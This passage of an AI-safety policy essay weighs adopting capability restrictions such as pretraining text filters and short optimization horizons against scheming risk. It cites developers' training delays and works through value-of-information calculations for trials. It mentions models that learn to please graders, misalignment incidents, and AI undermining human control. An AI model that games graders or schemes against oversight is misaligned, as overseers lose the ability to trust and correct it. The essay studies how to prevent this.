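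Those forecasts deal with the hardest case, in which the capacity has not yet appeared. Once a restricted and an unrestricted model both score above the floor, a developer can measure the gap between them at several sizes and extrapolate it to larger models by the usual methods, which can predict much further ahead than those forecasts. This is the best argument for staged adoption, but the gap is harder to extrapolate than a single score because small errors in each model's curve can be as large as the gap.

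For both text filters and short optimization horizons, starting with the restriction and lifting it later preserves more options than starting without it. A developer can lift a text filter in a later training stage but can't impose one on a model already trained on the text. Similarly, a developer can lengthen a short optimization horizon by resuming reinforcement learning with a longer one. Shortening the horizon is less reliable, because a model that has already learned to please its grader over long episodes may keep doing so.

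In a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies warned that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Shorter generations make each step in compute smaller, but leave less time to study one model before training the next.

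Even so, Anthropic has recently accepted a delay much longer than many trials would need. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The announcement, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), describes this delay as very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. A commenter asked whether the company might have finished one round of pretraining and be using the time for post-training. In that case, the delay would have set the company back much less.

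The delay probably has little effect on the overall pace of progress. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A developer could also continue other research during a trial, so a six-week trial need not delay its research by six weeks, although it might still delay its product by that long.

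Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable models. If this continued throughout rapid AI-driven progress, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Two weeks would be enough time to test existing restricted and unrestricted copies, but far too little to pretrain another.

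These cases are useful mainly as evidence about how much time developers will give up, how strictly they keep to thresholds, and which measurements fail. None of them tested a capacity restriction. Anthropic changed when it trains and uses models, METR reviewed a risk assessment, and Google accidentally penalized what a model wrote.

Some of the competitive pressure may also be weaker than it looks. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slower progress in the United States would slow Chinese companies too, since they would have weaker American models to learn from and weaker algorithms to steal. This argument applies when all the leading US companies slow down together, and much less when one company spends six weeks on a trial while its American rivals do not.

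### Evidence that arrives together with the danger

Critics of staged adoption can object that a developer can't learn what is lost by restricting a capability without first building a model that has it, and that model may already be dangerous. Waiting for evidence would then defeat the purpose of the restriction.

Since scheming has other requirements too, there may be models with enough situational awareness or planning ability for a trial but no inclination to scheme. A new generation could jump over this safe range, however. If a capacity becomes measurable at some level of compute and dangerous at three times that level, and each generation uses 4.5 times as much compute as the last, there is about a 27% chance that no finished model will fall in between. (This assumes that the position of the generations relative to the range is random on a logarithmic scale.)

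The developer can reduce that chance by testing checkpoints during pretraining, since a large model passes through the intermediate levels of compute as it trains. Each checkpoint would need a short round of post-training before it could attempt realistic work. This still assumes that the safe range exists, and a capability that appears suddenly might be dangerous from the start.

Another reply is that a laboratory can control a trial much more tightly than a product. It can isolate the model, give it no access to real systems, and delete it afterwards. Isolation limits the harm from a single trial, but it doesn't help if the problem occurs during training itself. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. Cotra adds that there are no settled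 methods for measuring whether AI systems would try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. A developer therefore can't be sure that its present model is still in the safe range.

The objection is most serious for a capability threshold combined with a pretraining filter, because the unfiltered model already exists by the time it crosses the threshold. The objection is much less serious if the developer adopts the restriction first and tests its cost by lifting it from a copy. Most of the evidence then comes from the restricted model, and the only unrestricted model is the isolated copy. However, the developer has to accept an unmeasured cost for at least one generation.

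### When a trial is worth its price

A trial has value only if its result could change the developer's decision. For example, a developer considering a text filter for its next flagship model might estimate that a serious sabotage incident would cost it $4 billion. It thinks the filter is equally likely to reduce the chance of such an incident by 1 or 3 percentage points, which would be worth $40 million or $120 million, an average of $80 million. It also thinks the filter is equally likely to cost $20 million or $120 million in lost revenue, an average of $70 million.

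Without a trial, the laboratory should adopt the filter, for an expected gain of $10 million. A trial of the cost helps only if it reveals that the cost is $120 million. The laboratory would then drop the filter and avoid an expected loss of $40 million. If the trial never gives a false alarm,

value of the trial = chance that the cost is large × chance that the trial reveals it × loss avoided.

Here that is 0.5 × d × $40 million, or d × $20 million, where d is the chance that the trial reveals a large cost. With invented values of d and a price for each trial:

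| Trial | Chance of revealing a large cost | Value | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very small models | 10% | $2 million | $0.5 million |
| Late-stage trial on a flagship copy | 50% | $10 million | $8 million |
| Twin of a smaller production model | 80% | $16 million | $20 million |

Each value assumes that the laboratory runs only that trial. The late-stage trial is worth slightly more than it costs, and a two-week delay to the release would cancel that gain if each week cost $1 million. The twin costs more than it is worth for a single decision, but its value would double to $32 million if the result also applied to the next generation and the stakes there were the same.

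The small-model trial looks well worth its price only because the laboratory already intends to adopt the filter. If the average reduction in risk were worth $60 million, the laboratory would start out intending to reject the filter, and it would need evidence of a low cost to change its mind. A matching score from the small models would lower its estimate of the average cost only from $70 million to about $67 million, which is still above $60 million. The trial could not change the decision, so it would be worth nothing. The late-stage trial would be worth $5 million, which is less than its price, and the twin would be worth $14 million.

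The same calculation applies to evidence about the benefit. In the original example, learning the exact reduction in risk would be worth $15 million, because the laboratory would drop the filter if the reduction were only 1 point. Learning the exact cost would be worth $20 million, and learning both would be worth no more than that, because the benefit no longer affects what the laboratory should do once it knows the cost. A laboratory that paid the sum of the two values to learn both would therefore overpay by $15 million.

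A trial to measure the filter's cost is worthwhile only if the benefit falls within the range of possible costs, $20 million to $120 million. The laboratory should adopt the filter if the benefit is above that range and reject it if the benefit is below. This matters most for very large harms. If the incident would do $100 billion of damage, reducing its probability by even 1 percentage point is worth $1 billion, and the laboratory should spend its money on finding out whether the filter reduces the risk at all. A company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the benefit and may reject the filter when it should adopt it.

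Being able to lift a restriction later also changes the answer. In the original example, suppose the laboratory could respond to a high cost discovered after release by midtraining the model on the removed text, which would limit the total loss to $60 million. Adopting the filter would then be worthwhile even if the cost were high, because the average reduction in risk is worth $80 million, as long as most of it survives the midtraining. The laboratory would have no reason to pay for a trial to measure the cost first. Reversing a decision to reject the filter would be more expensive, because the laboratory would have to pretrain the flagship again for $100 million.
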